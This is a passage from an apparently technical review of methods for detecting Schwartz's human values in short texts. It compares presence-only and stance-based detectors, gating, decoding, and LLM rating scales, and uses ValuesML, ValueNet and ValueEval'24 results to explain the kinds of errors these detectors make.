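Annotators in different countries also labeled texts differently. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, count 4,992 labels in 250 Hebrew texts and 2,590 in 408 English texts. They warn that similar sentences in different languages may therefore have different labels. Their system, which won the presence task, had a shared encoder and separate final layers for each language, so it could learn each team's labeling habits. It also received the two previous sentences and their labels as input, because annotators had seen the whole text.

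GPT-4o came sixth overall but first on humility, where the fine-tuned models had few training examples. In later tests on English translations of the same sentences, two open models scored about the same as GPT-4o. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.24 with examples in the prompt. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.24 without examples, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.29. Qwen gave 1.07 labels per sentence, nearly twice the annotators' average of 0.58, so much of its error may have come from applying labels less strictly than they did.

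These results come from older models. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are generations behind the strongest models of late 2026, and Gemma 2 9B was small even when it was new. Their scores don't show whether a current model detects values well, so an auditor who wants to know should run that model on the test sentences.

### Does it help to ask first whether there is any value?

Half of the sentences express no value, so filtering them out first seems natural. A presence gate is a classifier that predicts whether a sentence expresses any value, and a hard gate deletes every value label from the sentences it rejects.

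A gate can only delete labels. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the sentences about tradition, and the gate keeps 90% of those. The whole system's recall is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. No gate can raise it above 0.60, so gating helps only if it removes enough false alarms to make up for the true cases it loses.

In Yeste and Rosso's single-sentence study, adding a gate to filter out sentences that express no value barely improved classification. The best gated system had a macro-F1 of 0.313 on the nineteen values, compared with 0.311 for the plain model without a gate. An ungated model with extra input from LIWC-22, software that sorts words into psychological categories, reached 0.320. Yeste and Rosso conclude that presence is reliably learnable because their gates had an F1 of about 0.74, but a gate that let every sentence through would score 0.67, since 51% of the test sentences express a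 value.

Gates can look much better than this if researchers score only the sentences that pass. In Yeste and Rosso's study of broad groups of values, the validation score for the pair growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when they counted only sentences that had passed the gate. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without a gate. Values are more common among the sentences that pass, which raises F1, and the score leaves out the true cases that the gate rejected.

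Two less elegant changes did improve scores in the single-sentence study. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 added 0.030 to the plain model's score. Averaging the probabilities of three slightly different DeBERTa models raised the score to 0.332, the study's best result. Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once, and elsewhere they advise caution about differences below 0.01 to 0.02, so the ranking of the 0.311, 0.313 and 0.320 results is uncertain. The gain from lowering the threshold is larger than that range.

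Even 0.332 is below the 2024 winner's 0.39, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The winner used larger models and the texts in their original languages, while Yeste and Rosso used machine translations and a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Yeste and Rosso also describe 0.28 as the best earlier result on the English version, but Legkas and colleagues report that their system came first on that version too.

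### Decoding with the circle of values

An ordinary detector predicts each of the nineteen values separately, so it may label a sentence with values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso tried to use the circle to choose the whole set of labels at once. They changed only decoding, the final step, which turns the trained classifier's probabilities into labels.

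Their decoder scores each candidate set of labels. Each label in the set adds the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of its threshold, which is positive if the probability is above the threshold. A pair of values within two steps of each other on the circle raises the score by up to 0.1. A pair at least eight steps apart, close to the maximum of nine, lowers the score by 0.2. The decoder outputs the set with the highest total.

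Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the classifier gives power–dominance a high probability. Universalism–concern, on the far side of the circle, has a probability of 0.32. That contributes log(0.32/0.68) − log(0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.09, which is less than the penalty of 0.2, so the decoder drops the label. At a probability of 0.40, the contribution would be 0.44 and the label would stay. The circle therefore changes the result only for labels whose probabilities are close to the threshold.

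The decoder changed about 2.5% of the test sentences, and macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.294. Yeste and Rosso had picked the settings so that F1 would not drop. The labels did fit the circle better on a measure they designed for the purpose, scoring 0.548 instead of 0.563, where lower is better. A circle with the values in random order brought almost no improvement, and neither did distances based on which values occur together in the training data. So Schwartz's ordering does affect that measure, but a better fit to the theory doesn't mean that the labels agree better with human readers.

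The penalty may also be unsuited to presence labels. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of an argument that social media may make people less polite but fosters free speech. The argument refers to both interpersonal conformity and self-direction because they conflict. Schwartz's theory predicts that people will support one value at the expense of another on the far side of the circle, but a decoder that only has presence labels penalizes the pair, because training has removed the information about whether the text supports or opposes each value.

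### How training discards direction

The ValuesML annotations that these detectors learn from do contain a kind of direction, attained or constrained. Before training, Yeste and Rosso merge the two columns:

present = 1 if attained + constrained > 0, otherwise 0

This is what happens to four invented sentences about tradition:

| Sentence | Attained | Constrained | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
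| "We must keep the old festival alive" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Good riddance to the old festival" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I wish the old festival had a future" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "The bus leaves at nine" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can do the same with ValueNet, the dataset of everyday situations that Borenstein and colleagues used. It rates each situation from −1 to +1 for a value. To train a presence-only detector on it, they relabel both +1 and −1 as "present" and 0 as "absent".

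One reason to merge the directions is that it leaves more examples per class. Humility has 107 training sentences, so splitting them by direction would leave at most 53 for the less common direction, and the model would have to learn 38 classes instead of 19. Merging also makes the labels compatible with ValueEval'23 and the word lists, which have no directions, so researchers can train on several datasets or compare several detectors. Two teams in the 2023 competition, for example, trained their models on ValueNet before training them on the competition's arguments. Some researchers merge because they aren't studying direction, which is the reason Yeste and Rosso give in the study of the circle.

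The detector can't learn whether a text supports or opposes a value, because the labels no longer contain that information. "We must keep the old festival alive" and "Good riddance to the old festival" have the same target, so training pushes the probability of tradition toward 1 for both. A higher probability means that the detector is more confident that tradition comes up, not that the text is more in favour of it.

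Merging after classification avoids most of this loss. The software in the Methods Hub tutorial includes the 2024 winner's classifier, which can give separate scores for attained and constrained. The user adds these to get a score for presence. If a sentence gets 0.35 for each, the sum is 0.70, a fairly confident yes for presence even though neither score alone would pass a threshold of 0.5. The two original scores remain available.

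## How stance-based detectors work

Researchers train a stance-based detector with separate labels for support and opposition. The table illustrates five designs, using invented numbers and an invented sentence, "Good riddance to the old festival, now people can do as they like", which opposes tradition and supports self-direction.

| Design | What the model reads | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One three-way classifier per value | The sentence | Tradition classifier: supports 0.07, opposes 0.82, neutral 0.11 |
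| Two-stage detector | The sentence, often with the value's name | Tradition present: 0.90. This passes the threshold, so a second model adds a stance: opposes |
| One output per value and direction | The sentence | 38 probabilities, including 0.80 for tradition (opposed) and 0.60 for self-direction–action (supported) |
| Entailment-style model | The sentence with "tradition", then the sentence with "self-direction" | Opposes, then supports |
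| Language model with a scale | The sentence and written instructions | Tradition −2, self-direction +1 |

The three-way classifier is the basic design in research on stance toward politicians and policies. It computes one score *z* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*<sub>opposes</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>opposes</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>supports</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>opposes</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>neutral</sub></sup>)

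Scores of 0.5 for support, 3.0 for opposition and 1.0 for neutral give the probabilities in the table. These probabilities add up to 1, so the classifier must assign one label per value. According to *Stance Detection on Social Media*, researchers usually train a separate model for each target. That works for five politicians but is awkward for nineteen values, because each model is trained only on its own value's labels, and some values have very few.

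Some models use a single encoder for all the values and give each value two separate yes-or-no outputs, one for support and one for opposition. Such a model can report both for the same value, which suits a text that praises one custom and mocks another. However, each output has fewer examples to learn from than a presence output would.

Entailment-style models adapt the standard task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis. In *Philo of Alexandria at Touché*, Yeste, Coll-Ardanuy and Rosso (2024) used the sentence as the premise and the value's name as the hypothesis, and trained DeBERTa to label each pair "attained" or "constrained". One model handles all nineteen values, so what it learns about words like "banned" or "thriving" from common values can help with rare ones, but it has to run once for each value. This model was the second stage of a two-stage system, so the entailment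 and two-stage designs can overlap.

### ValueNet

Borenstein and colleagues trained their stance model on ValueNet. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built this dataset from 21,374 descriptions of everyday situations, using keywords to find situations relevant to each of Schwartz's ten original values. The descriptions average about twelve tokens (words or word pieces). Typical examples are "I miss mom" and "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed".

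For ValueNet, four crowdworkers judged how each situation affects a value, which is closer to attainment than to stance. They answered yes, no or unrelated, which Qiu and colleagues coded as +1, −1 and 0. Raw agreement was 64.9%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.48. Qiu and colleagues kept only the situations on which at least three of the four workers agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many hard cases, so a model's score on ValueNet probably overstates how well it would do on ordinary posts.

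A zero in ValueNet means "unrelated". The workers had no separate option for a text that brings up a value without taking a side, so a three-way classifier trained on these labels learns to recognise irrelevant texts rather than neutral ones. In one version of the dataset, the researchers also added situations the workers had disagreed on, labelling them "unrelated". BERT's F1 on the zeros rose from 0.50 to 0.55, but its F1 on the +1 labels fell from 0.51 to 0.41.

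Most of the models that Qiu and colleagues tested output a single number between −1 and +1, which they rounded to the nearest label. They trained these models to minimise squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible labels:

best prediction = P(+1) − P(−1)

Suppose the evidence in a text gives +1 and −1 a 45% chance each, and 0 a 10% chance. The best prediction is then 0, which means "unrelated", although the text is 90% likely to be relevant. The prediction rounds to +1 only if the probability of support exceeds the probability of opposition by more than 0.5. This may partly explain why BERT found only 39% of the situations labelled +1, even though 71% of its +1 predictions were right. A three-way classifier avoids the problem because it keeps the three probabilities separate.

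Qiu and colleagues trained one three-way classifier, using an encoder called BART. They report that it had the highest accuracy, 0.67, but found none of the −1 situations. These results conflict, because about half of the test situations are labelled −1, judging by the other models' scores, and a classifier that missed all of them could not have an accuracy above about 0.5. The most likely explanation is an error in the results table. If the software numbered the three classes 0, 1 and 2, the scores listed under 0 would belong to the −1 class, and BART's F1 on opposition would be 0.76 instead of zero.

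### A two-stage system, step by step

Borenstein and colleagues used two DeBERTa models to measure values on Reddit. For each post, the system works as follows:

1. It joins the name of a value, such as "tradition", to the text of the post.
2. The presence model reads both and outputs a probability that the post expresses the value. The researchers trained this model on ValueNet, with +1 and −1 merged, and on a collection of short arguments.
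3. If the probability is 0.5 or lower, the system records no stance.
4. If it is above 0.5, the stance model reads the same input and outputs a polarity between −1 and +1. The researchers trained this model only on ValueNet situations labelled −1 or +1.
5. The system repeats this for all ten values.

A forum's stance toward a value is the average polarity of the posts that passed the threshold. A post with a presence probability of 0.51 therefore counts as much as one with 0.99, and a post with 0.49 doesn't count at all.

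The stance model was trained without neutral examples, so it has no neutral label. This matters when the presence model makes a mistake or a relevant post takes no side. For example, the presence model was more than 80% confident that a question about people's favourite song to perform live expressed power. The stance model then has to place that question on a line from opposing power to supporting it. Borenstein and colleagues could not have noticed this problem when they tested the stance model, because they left out the posts that annotators had marked as neutral or unrelated.

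These forced answers can distort a forum's average. When a classifier has little evidence, it tends to reproduce the balance of its training labels, and the scores in the ValueNet paper imply that about 70% of the nonzero labels are negative. Suppose the presence model flags 100 posts for tradition, but only 60 are about tradition. Of those, 40 are in favour and 20 against, so their net stance is (40 − 20) / 60 = +0.33. If the stance model labels 28 of the 40 mistaken posts as negative and 12 as positive, the net stance of all 100 falls to (52 − 48) / 100 = +0.04. A forum that clearly favours tradition would look almost evenly divided, even though the stance model had labelled every relevant post correctly.

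The stance model could be given a third class, trained on texts that the presence model wrongly flags and texts that discuss a value without taking a side. Somebody would have to label the second kind, because ValueNet has no category for them. This would work better than treating polarities close to zero as neutral, which would catch only some of the mistakes. A polarity of zero means only that the model cannot classify the text as for or against the value, and models often make confident predictions about texts unlike anything in their training data.

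The stance model also makes mistakes on relevant posts. For example, it labelled "Crypto traders using the war to make money. This is a new low" as positive toward power. The traders do gain wealth, which is part of power, but the writer is disgusted. A model trained on labels that record how a situation affects a value is likely to make this kind of error.

### How errors compound

A two-stage detector labels an opposing text correctly only if both stages succeed:

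share labelled correctly = presence recall × stance accuracy on the texts found

Suppose the presence model finds half of the texts that oppose tradition, and the stance model correctly labels 83% of those. The detector as a whole then correctly labels 0.50 × 0.83 = 0.415, or about 42%, of opposing texts. Out of 100 opposing texts, it misses 50, labels 41 or 42 as opposing and labels the other 8 or 9 as supporting. A paper could truthfully report a stance accuracy of 83% even though the detector gets most opposing texts wrong.

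In this example, better presence detection would help much more than better stance detection. A perfect stance model would raise the share from 42% to 50%, while raising presence recall to 0.70 would bring it to 58%.

False alarms compound in a similar way. Suppose a collection has 100 supporting and 100 opposing texts, and the presence model flags 50 of each, along with 100 texts that have nothing to do with tradition, so half of its flags are false alarms. If the stance model splits the irrelevant texts evenly between "supports" and "opposes", the detector outputs "opposes" 100 times, and only 41 or 42 of those labels are right.

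A single model with 38 outputs has the same problem as a presence model. It misses an opposing text whenever its output for "tradition, opposed" stays below the threshold. But its developers can't tell as easily whether it failed to detect the value or got the direction wrong.

### Attainment in ValueEval'24

The largest public test of direction is the second task of ValueEval'24, in which teams had to detect whether a sentence from the ValuesML corpus describes a value as attained or constrained. Attainment is different from stance, but detectors for both use the same architectures. The table lists each team's best macro-F1 score on each task, from *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024).

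| System | How it decides direction | Presence | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis | Separate model that reads only the sentence | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Aydin and colleagues | 38 outputs | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Yeste and colleagues | Entailment-style model | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| BERT baseline | 38 outputs | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | No attempt | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Random | Random | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The attainment scores are much higher than the presence scores partly because the attainment task is easier. It has only two possible answers, and the organisers scored direction only where human annotators had marked the value as present. A system therefore lost no attainment points for assigning a direction to an absent value or failing to detect a present one.

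So some of the results look absurd. Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, removed humility from the training data because it was rare, so the presence models never detected it. The submission still scored 0.74 on whether humility was attained. Another team scored 0.07 on presence, barely better than random, but 0.81 on attainment.

The 0.83 therefore measures how well a system judges direction after a person has found the value. The competition didn't score both steps together, but if 83% of a system's correct presence labels also have the right direction, its combined F1 is roughly 0.83 times its presence F1. For Yunis's system, that is 0.83 × 0.35 ≈ 0.29. An analyst running it on unlabelled news articles should expect performance closer to 0.29 than to 0.83.

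Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. The team that used GPT-4o didn't attempt the attainment task, yet its file scored 0.70. A program that labelled every value as attained would get that score if 54% of the scored cases were attained and F1 counted only the "attained" labels, since 2 × 0.54 × 1 / 1.54 ≈ 0.70. On the same assumptions, random guessing would score 0.54 / 1.04 ≈ 0.52, which matches the table. The best systems beat random guessing by 0.31, but they probably beat a program that always answers "attained" by only about 0.13.

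The choice of architecture made little difference. Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (*Edward Said at Touché*) submitted a RoBERTa model, another relative of BERT, with 38 outputs. They had repeated the training examples for fourteen rare or poorly detected labels, such as "tradition, constrained", four times. For RoBERTa, this repetition raised the presence score from 0.23 to 0.28 but lowered the attainment score from 0.84 to 0.83. After the deadline they tested a DeBERTa model without the repetition, and it scored 0.85. Changing the encoder and the training data changed the score by more than the difference between any two of the three architectures.

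### Models that ignore the value

Yunis's attainment model tied for first even though its input doesn't include the name of the value. It classifies each sentence as describing something attained or constrained, and the system applies that label to every value in the sentence.

This works because many signs of direction don't depend on the value. In one of Yunis's examples, relatives of the dead had hoped for justice "and that hasn't happened". Those last words would signal "constrained" for almost any value. It also helps that about 94% of the labelled sentences have one value or none. Only about a fifth of the labels that count toward the attainment score come from sentences with several values, and in some of those sentences all the values point the same way.

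The approach fails when a text supports one value and opposes another. "Good riddance to the old festival, now people can do as they like" opposes tradition and supports self-direction, so a model that assigns one direction per sentence must get one of them wrong. Yunis acknowledges that this simplification prevents the direction from depending on the value. Such conflicts are likely to be more common in longer texts and in arguments, since people often argue for one value at the expense of another. The arguments in ValueEval'23 average about three values each. A chatbot responding to a moral dilemma may also weigh several values against each other, and a model like this one would assign the same direction to all of them.

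Stance classifiers that ignore their target have the same problem. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) gives the example of a tweet that praises Donald Trump and so implicitly opposes Hillary Clinton. *Stanceformer* (2024) includes the tweet "Remember, #God has it all worked out", which is against atheism. A fine-tuned model labelled it as favouring atheism, apparently because the wording is so positive.

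A model given the target doesn't necessarily use it. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) examines tweets that support, deny or question a rumour, and compares models given the original rumour with one that isn't. The model without the rumour did well on tweets with explicit stance words. On tweets that make sense only in context, three of the models given the rumour didn't correctly identify any supporting or denying tweets that the model without it had missed. A fourth did better on supporting tweets of this kind but worse on denying ones.

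A detector that takes the value's name as input, like Borenstein's, may still base its answer for every value on the general tone of the text. A simple check is to collect texts that support one value and oppose another, then run the detector on each text twice, once with each value's name. If it nearly always gives the same answer both times, its output depends little on which value is named.

### Language models that score on a scale

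A prompted language model can rate how a text treats each value without training on labelled examples, but the result depends on how the scale is worded. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, have a model score all ten original values in one prompt so that it can account for trade-offs between them. They describe the scale as running from 1, "not important at all", to 5, "very important", but the prompt defines the lowest level as "contradicted". Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, used the same method with GPT-4o-mini and kept only values that scored at least 4.

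| Score | Name | Definition | Cut-off at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicted | The answer denies, criticises or opposes the value | Dropped |
| 2 | Absent | The answer doesn't mention or imply the value | Dropped |
| 3 | Mentioned but not important | The value plays no significant role in the reasoning | Dropped |
| 4 | Present but not central | The value helps to shape the answer | Kept |
| 5 | Most important | Removing the value would change the answer's meaning | Kept |

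This scale combines direction and importance. Levels 2 to 5 measure how much a value matters to the answer, while level 1 covers opposition of any strength, from a passing joke to a sustained attack. The levels also overlap. An essay attacking tradition fits level 1 because it opposes the value, but it also fits level 5 because it would lose its meaning without tradition. An essay that weighs both sides of tradition could also get a 5, since level 5's definition doesn't require support.

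A cut-off at 4 keeps the values that drive an answer's reasoning and drops passing mentions, which can be useful. But it also treats opposing a value the same as not mentioning it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an answer defends school uniforms because they preserve tradition and discipline, and scores 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction. Only tradition remains after the cut-off, so this answer, which argued against letting students choose their clothes, looks the same as one that never raised the subject. The output omits values that a text attacks, so it isn't a presence label, and it has no category for opposition, so it isn't a stance label either.

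Averaging the raw scores can also make very different models look the same. If one model gives 50 answers that score 5 for tradition and 50 that score 1, its average is 3, the same as for a model that mentions tradition in passing in all 100 answers. An analyst who has the raw scores should first count the 1s separately.

The cut-off suits Parappan and Henao's aim of finding the values behind the GPT-4-generated judgments in ValuePrism. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of the resulting labels and marked 95% as correct. But this sample contained only values that had passed the cut-off, so the 95% is an estimate of precision. It doesn't show how many values the model wrongly scored at 3 or below, or whether its 1s were cases of opposition.

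Other recent scales handle opposition differently. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses five labels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", with neutral in the middle. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses a scale from −2 (strongly rejecting a value) to +2 (strongly holding it). On both scales a higher score always means more support, so a cut-off or an average is easier to interpret. The prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a scale of how far a text reflects a value, from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept"). It has no separate level for opposition, so a text that attacks tradition and a text about bus timetables should both get low scores for tradition.

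A symmetrical scale can still confuse neutrality with absence. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, for example, the middle label covers any response that neither supports nor opposes the value, even if the value never comes up. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using −1, 0 and +1 for stance and a separate mark for values that don't come up. It treats that mark as 0 when measuring how well a model's dialogue matches its stated values, but keeps the two apart when tracking whether a value disappears between the model's reasoning and its final dialogue. Otherwise, a value the model had dropped would look like one on which it had become neutral.

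## The errors each kind makes on short texts

A detector with a macro-F1 of 0.3 is often wrong, but the score doesn't show how. Some errors roughly cancel out over a thousand texts, while others skew the results in one direction and make a newspaper or a language model look more traditional, or more hostile to tradition, than it is.

### Why one sentence is hard

The sentence "This year they held it in a car park" contains no sign of any value on its own, but in an article about the decline of a village festival it is a complaint that bears on tradition. The ValuesML annotators saw whole texts, which average 28 sentences in the English version, but most detectors get one sentence at a time. Detection is no easier on Reddit, where half of the posts and comments that Borenstein and colleagues analysed have 26 words or fewer, and their detector processes a comment without the post it answers.

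Even a complete text may leave the value unstated. Yeste and Rosso (2026) point out in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* that political writers usually appeal to values indirectly. A claim about migration can appeal to societal security without mentioning safety, so the reader has to infer the connection.

Length itself seems to matter less than one might expect. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 short Russian texts and found no relation between a text's length and whether the models identified its value. In *Less Is Moral* (2026), a detector of moral foundations lost the most accuracy on new data mainly where the texts were short and also socially ambiguous. Both results make sense if the errors come from a lack of evidence in the text, since a three-word slogan can make its value clear while a long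 anecdote may not.

### Does more context help?

Yeste and Rosso tested whether supplying the missing context helps, using the 14,569 ValuesML test sentences in English. They gave each model the target sentence alone, with up to two neighbouring sentences on either side (a window), or within its document. For the encoders, they marked the target and added whole sentences around it until they reached a limit of 824 tokens.

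They also tested whether explanations of the values help. They wrote 58 short passages (19 definitions, 25 annotation guidelines and 14 comparisons between values). In half the conditions, a search program added the two passages closest in meaning to the input. They trained two DeBERTa encoders three times each and prompted three language models without labelled examples. The table gives macro-F1 for presence, with "+" marking the added passages.

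| Model (parameters) | Sentence | Sentence + | Window | Window + | Document | Document + |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
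| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Adding the whole document helped both encoders, by 0.025 and 0.038, and hurt all three language models, though Mistral only slightly. Yeste and Rosso's explanation is that an encoder can learn during training how to use the surrounding text, while for a prompted model that text mostly adds unrelated material. A prompted model may assign the target sentence values that appear elsewhere in the article. More context didn't always help the encoders, since the window made the larger one clearly worse.

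The added passages raised the score in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced them with two passages drawn at random from the same 58. When Gemma was given a window or a whole document, random passages barely changed its score, so the gain came from the passages being relevant. The smaller encoder, given whole documents, scored 0.285 without passages, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with relevant ones, so random passages produced nearly all of its gain. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the encoder benefits from exposure to the definitions. That is plausible, but they didn't test passages unrelated to values, so any extra text might have had a similar effect.

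The smallest model, an encoder with 184 million parameters trained on labelled sentences, beat a language model with 123 billion parameters that had no such training. This difference in training makes the result limited evidence against large models. The three language models also come from different families, and none of them is recent. Joining the passages to the input gave the smaller encoder a score of 0.314. More elaborate methods, which encoded the passages separately and combined them with the text later, did worse, scoring 0.294 and 0.301.

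More labels changed than the averages suggest. When the smaller encoder got the document instead of the sentence, its set of labels changed for 53% of sentences. Of those, 25% became exactly right, 18% stopped being right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was about 4 sentences in 100. The added passages changed 47% of the sets, with 23% corrected and 20% made wrong.

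In two sentences from one article, the same added context corrected one label and introduced an error in the other. In the first sentence, a minister argued that the country needs immigration to keep up its living standards. The encoder initially labelled this as benevolence–caring, but switched to societal security, the annotators' label, when it was also given the document and passages about societal security. In the second, a commissioner conceded that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The encoder correctly chose conformity–rules without the added context, but wrongly added societal security with it.

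Context helped most with values that depend on the social situation, raising F1 by 0.100 for hedonism, 0.089 for face and 0.086 for tradition. Some values remained hard to detect whatever the input. The best F1 from any model was 0.133 for conformity–interpersonal and 0.156 for self-direction–thought, compared with 0.594 for universalism–nature.

So context helps only modestly, and missing context can't be the main reason these detectors make errors. The best score in the table, 0.314, is barely above the 0.311 that Yeste and Rosso got in their single-sentence study by lowering the threshold on an older version of DeBERTa.

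### Errors about which value is present

A presence-only detector works as intended when it flags conformity in a rant against petty rules. The error is to read the flag as approval, which makes contested values look more popular than they are. The thirty forums where Borenstein and colleagues found the strongest signal for conformity include r/fuckHOA, where people complain about homeowners' associations, and r/ACAB, which is hostile to the police. The thirty with the strongest signal for benevolence include r/emotionalabuse and r/emotionalneglect, whose members probably care a great deal about benevolence because they have gone without it.

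Detectors can also mistake a topic word for a value. A notice that a church opens at nine on weekdays doesn't express tradition, but a detector may flag it because "church" appears in many sentences that do. In Yeste and Rosso's study, an encoder found achievement in a report that house prices had risen by less than 1% in a year, apparently because the report described prices as rising. Borenstein's presence model confidently flagged "This has to be one of the coolest shots in the MCU!", a comment about Marvel films, for tradition. It also assigned more than 80% confidence to conformity in a post about a man debating Marxism and Freud.

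Some of the published mistakes are less clear. The model found power in "You really gave it all you had very impressive content", a comment that is at least close to expressing achievement, a neighbouring value. Borenstein and colleagues count this as a false alarm because the annotators ranked it low for power. But the annotators ranked posts three at a time by how strongly each expressed the value, so a low rank doesn't prove that the value is absent.

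Topic errors inflate the count of any value tied to a common subject. A newspaper that lists more church services will score higher on tradition, even if it never discusses tradition as a value.

Detectors also confuse neighbouring values. "People are afraid to walk home at night" could be about personal security or societal security, depending on whether the writer means a street or a country. In Yeste and Rosso's passages, the advice is to choose personal security when the focus is on families, neighbourhoods or individuals, and societal security when it is on borders, national defence or law and order. The distinction is hard to automate. When Yeste and Rosso searched for passages to go with a sentence about the duties of a defence force, the two closest were the definitions of societal security and personal security.

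Chetvergov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on such confusions, although they used Schwartz's ten original values, which have only one kind of security. They asked language models to pick the main value in each of their 1,000 texts, 100 per value, and analysed twenty models that reliably gave usable answers. The models picked the right value 68% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 51% were next to the right one on the circle. Matching labels to texts at random, with the same number of errors and the same overused labels, would have given 24%.

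Several of the confusions went mostly one way:

| Correct value | Value chosen instead | Share of texts | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

This matters a lot for counts. Stimulation and hedonism exchange about equal numbers of texts, so their totals stay nearly right. Universalism loses texts to benevolence and gets few back. It made up 5.8% of the models' answers and tradition 6.7%, when each should have been 10%. The models typically classified a demand for equal treatment of everyone as kindness to a particular person, or an inherited custom as mere obedience.

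Merging the fine values into Schwartz's four broad groups would remove fewer than half of these errors, because 55% of the wrong answers crossed from one group to another. As a result, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Errors also differ between models, so an auditor can't use one model's error rates to correct another model's labels. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B, which was right 86% of the time overall, made most of these errors much less often.

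Some of the mistakes are less serious than they look, because each text could have only one right answer. In 68% of the wrong answers, the model ranked the correct value second or third, and a multi-label detector might have reported it along with the first choice. But Chetvergov and colleagues had selected texts that two other models assigned the same value, which probably made the set easier than ordinary writing.

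The last error in this group is missing a value that the text only implies. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on detecting stance in Arabic tweets. Opponents of electric cars often wrote about unstable power grids or the price of batteries without mentioning the cars, and systems that simply joined the target's name to the tweet struggled to make the connection. This should happen more often with values, because they are more abstract than cars. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) studies texts that use moral values to support demands. Some language models failed to recognise moral terms in these texts, typically when doing so required knowledge of the world or the culture. They also had trouble when the value and the demand were several sentences apart.

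Missed values lower the counts of some values more than others. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompted language models with fine-tuned encoders on moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments. The language models missed many more true cases than the encoders, particularly of loyalty and sanctity. Yet on the ValuesML sentences, Qwen2.5-72B gave nearly twice as many labels as the annotators did. Whether a prompted model finds too many values or too few seems to depend on the labels and the texts, so a test on similar material is needed to determine the direction of the error.

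The reference labels can also hide a detector's failure to find a second value in a sentence. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example from a manifesto, which argues that an apprenticeship should not rule out going to university. This appeals to both achievement and self-direction–action. The curators of ValuesML kept only the dominant values of each sentence, so many second values have no label. A detector trained on the corpus learns to ignore these values, and one that finds them scores lower.

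### Errors about which side the text takes

Borenstein and colleagues published six posts that their stance model and the annotators labeled differently. The test left out neutral posts, so in each case the annotators' label must be the opposite of the model's.

| Post | Value | Model | Annotators | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "God forbid you pay someone for their content that you enjoy." | Hedonism | Negative | Positive | Sarcasm |
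| Joke advice to reverse past speed cameras so that the police repay your fines | Conformity | Positive | Negative | Humour |
| "Crypto traders using the war to make money. This is a new low" | Power | Positive | Negative | The writer condemns what the post describes |
| "The double standards of western media towards third world countries" | Universalism | Positive | Negative | The post complains of a breach of the value |
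| A warning that coffee is a drug with consequences | Self-direction | Negative | Positive | Barely about the value |
| A question about whether a drifting UK would rejoin the US | Self-direction | Negative | Positive | Barely about the value |

The model was arguably right about the post on double standards. Its writer seems to object to unfair treatment of poorer countries, which is support for universalism. The annotators' "negative" label makes sense only if they were judging that the media violate the value, which their instructions allowed. For the post about crypto traders, they based the label on the writer's disgust instead. A model can't learn a consistent rule from labels that follow two different criteria.

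The two self-direction posts are doubtful for a different reason. On the 20 posts about self-direction, the two annotators agreed less than they would by chance (kappa = −0.27). Kappa was 0.77 for hedonism and stimulation, 0.67 for tradition, 0.61 for conformity, 0.30 for power and 0.26 for universalism. These figures are rough because there were only 20 posts per value, but they are a reason to trust the stance labels for tradition more than those for power.

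#### Negation

"We can't let the old festival die" supports tradition, although it contains a negation and the word "die". A classifier that gives too much weight to either will label the sentence as opposing tradition.

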